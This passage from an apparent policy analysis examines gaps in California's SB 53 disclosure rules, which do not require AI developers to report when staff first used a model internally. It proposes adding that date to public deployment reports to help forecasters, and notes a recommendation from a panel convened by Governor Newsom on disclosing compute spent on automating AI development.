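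The public can't see these summaries because the law exempts them from public records requests and restricts access to officials who need to know. Companies must also publish a report when they deploy a new model, but "deploy" means making it available to a third party, and excludes access mainly for development or testing. The report must include the release date, but neither rule requires companies to disclose when staff first used the model.

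Officials might be able to estimate when a model's internal use began. If the model is missing from one quarter's summary and appears in the next, that use probably began in between. This would date it to within about three months, and taking the midpoint would give a typical error of 26 days. But the law asks for summaries of risk assessments, not a list of models, so a company might not mention each model separately.

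Companies probably already know exactly when their staff first had access to each model. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they review risks when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company, and such decisions normally leave a record. Adding the date of first staff access to the public report would therefore take little extra work. It would give forecasters a comparable lag for every released model the law covers, but not for models that stay internal.

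California may soon revise its rules, and state legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that in November 2026 a panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. These disclosures could help explain a speedup in progress, but forecasters would still need dates to measure it.
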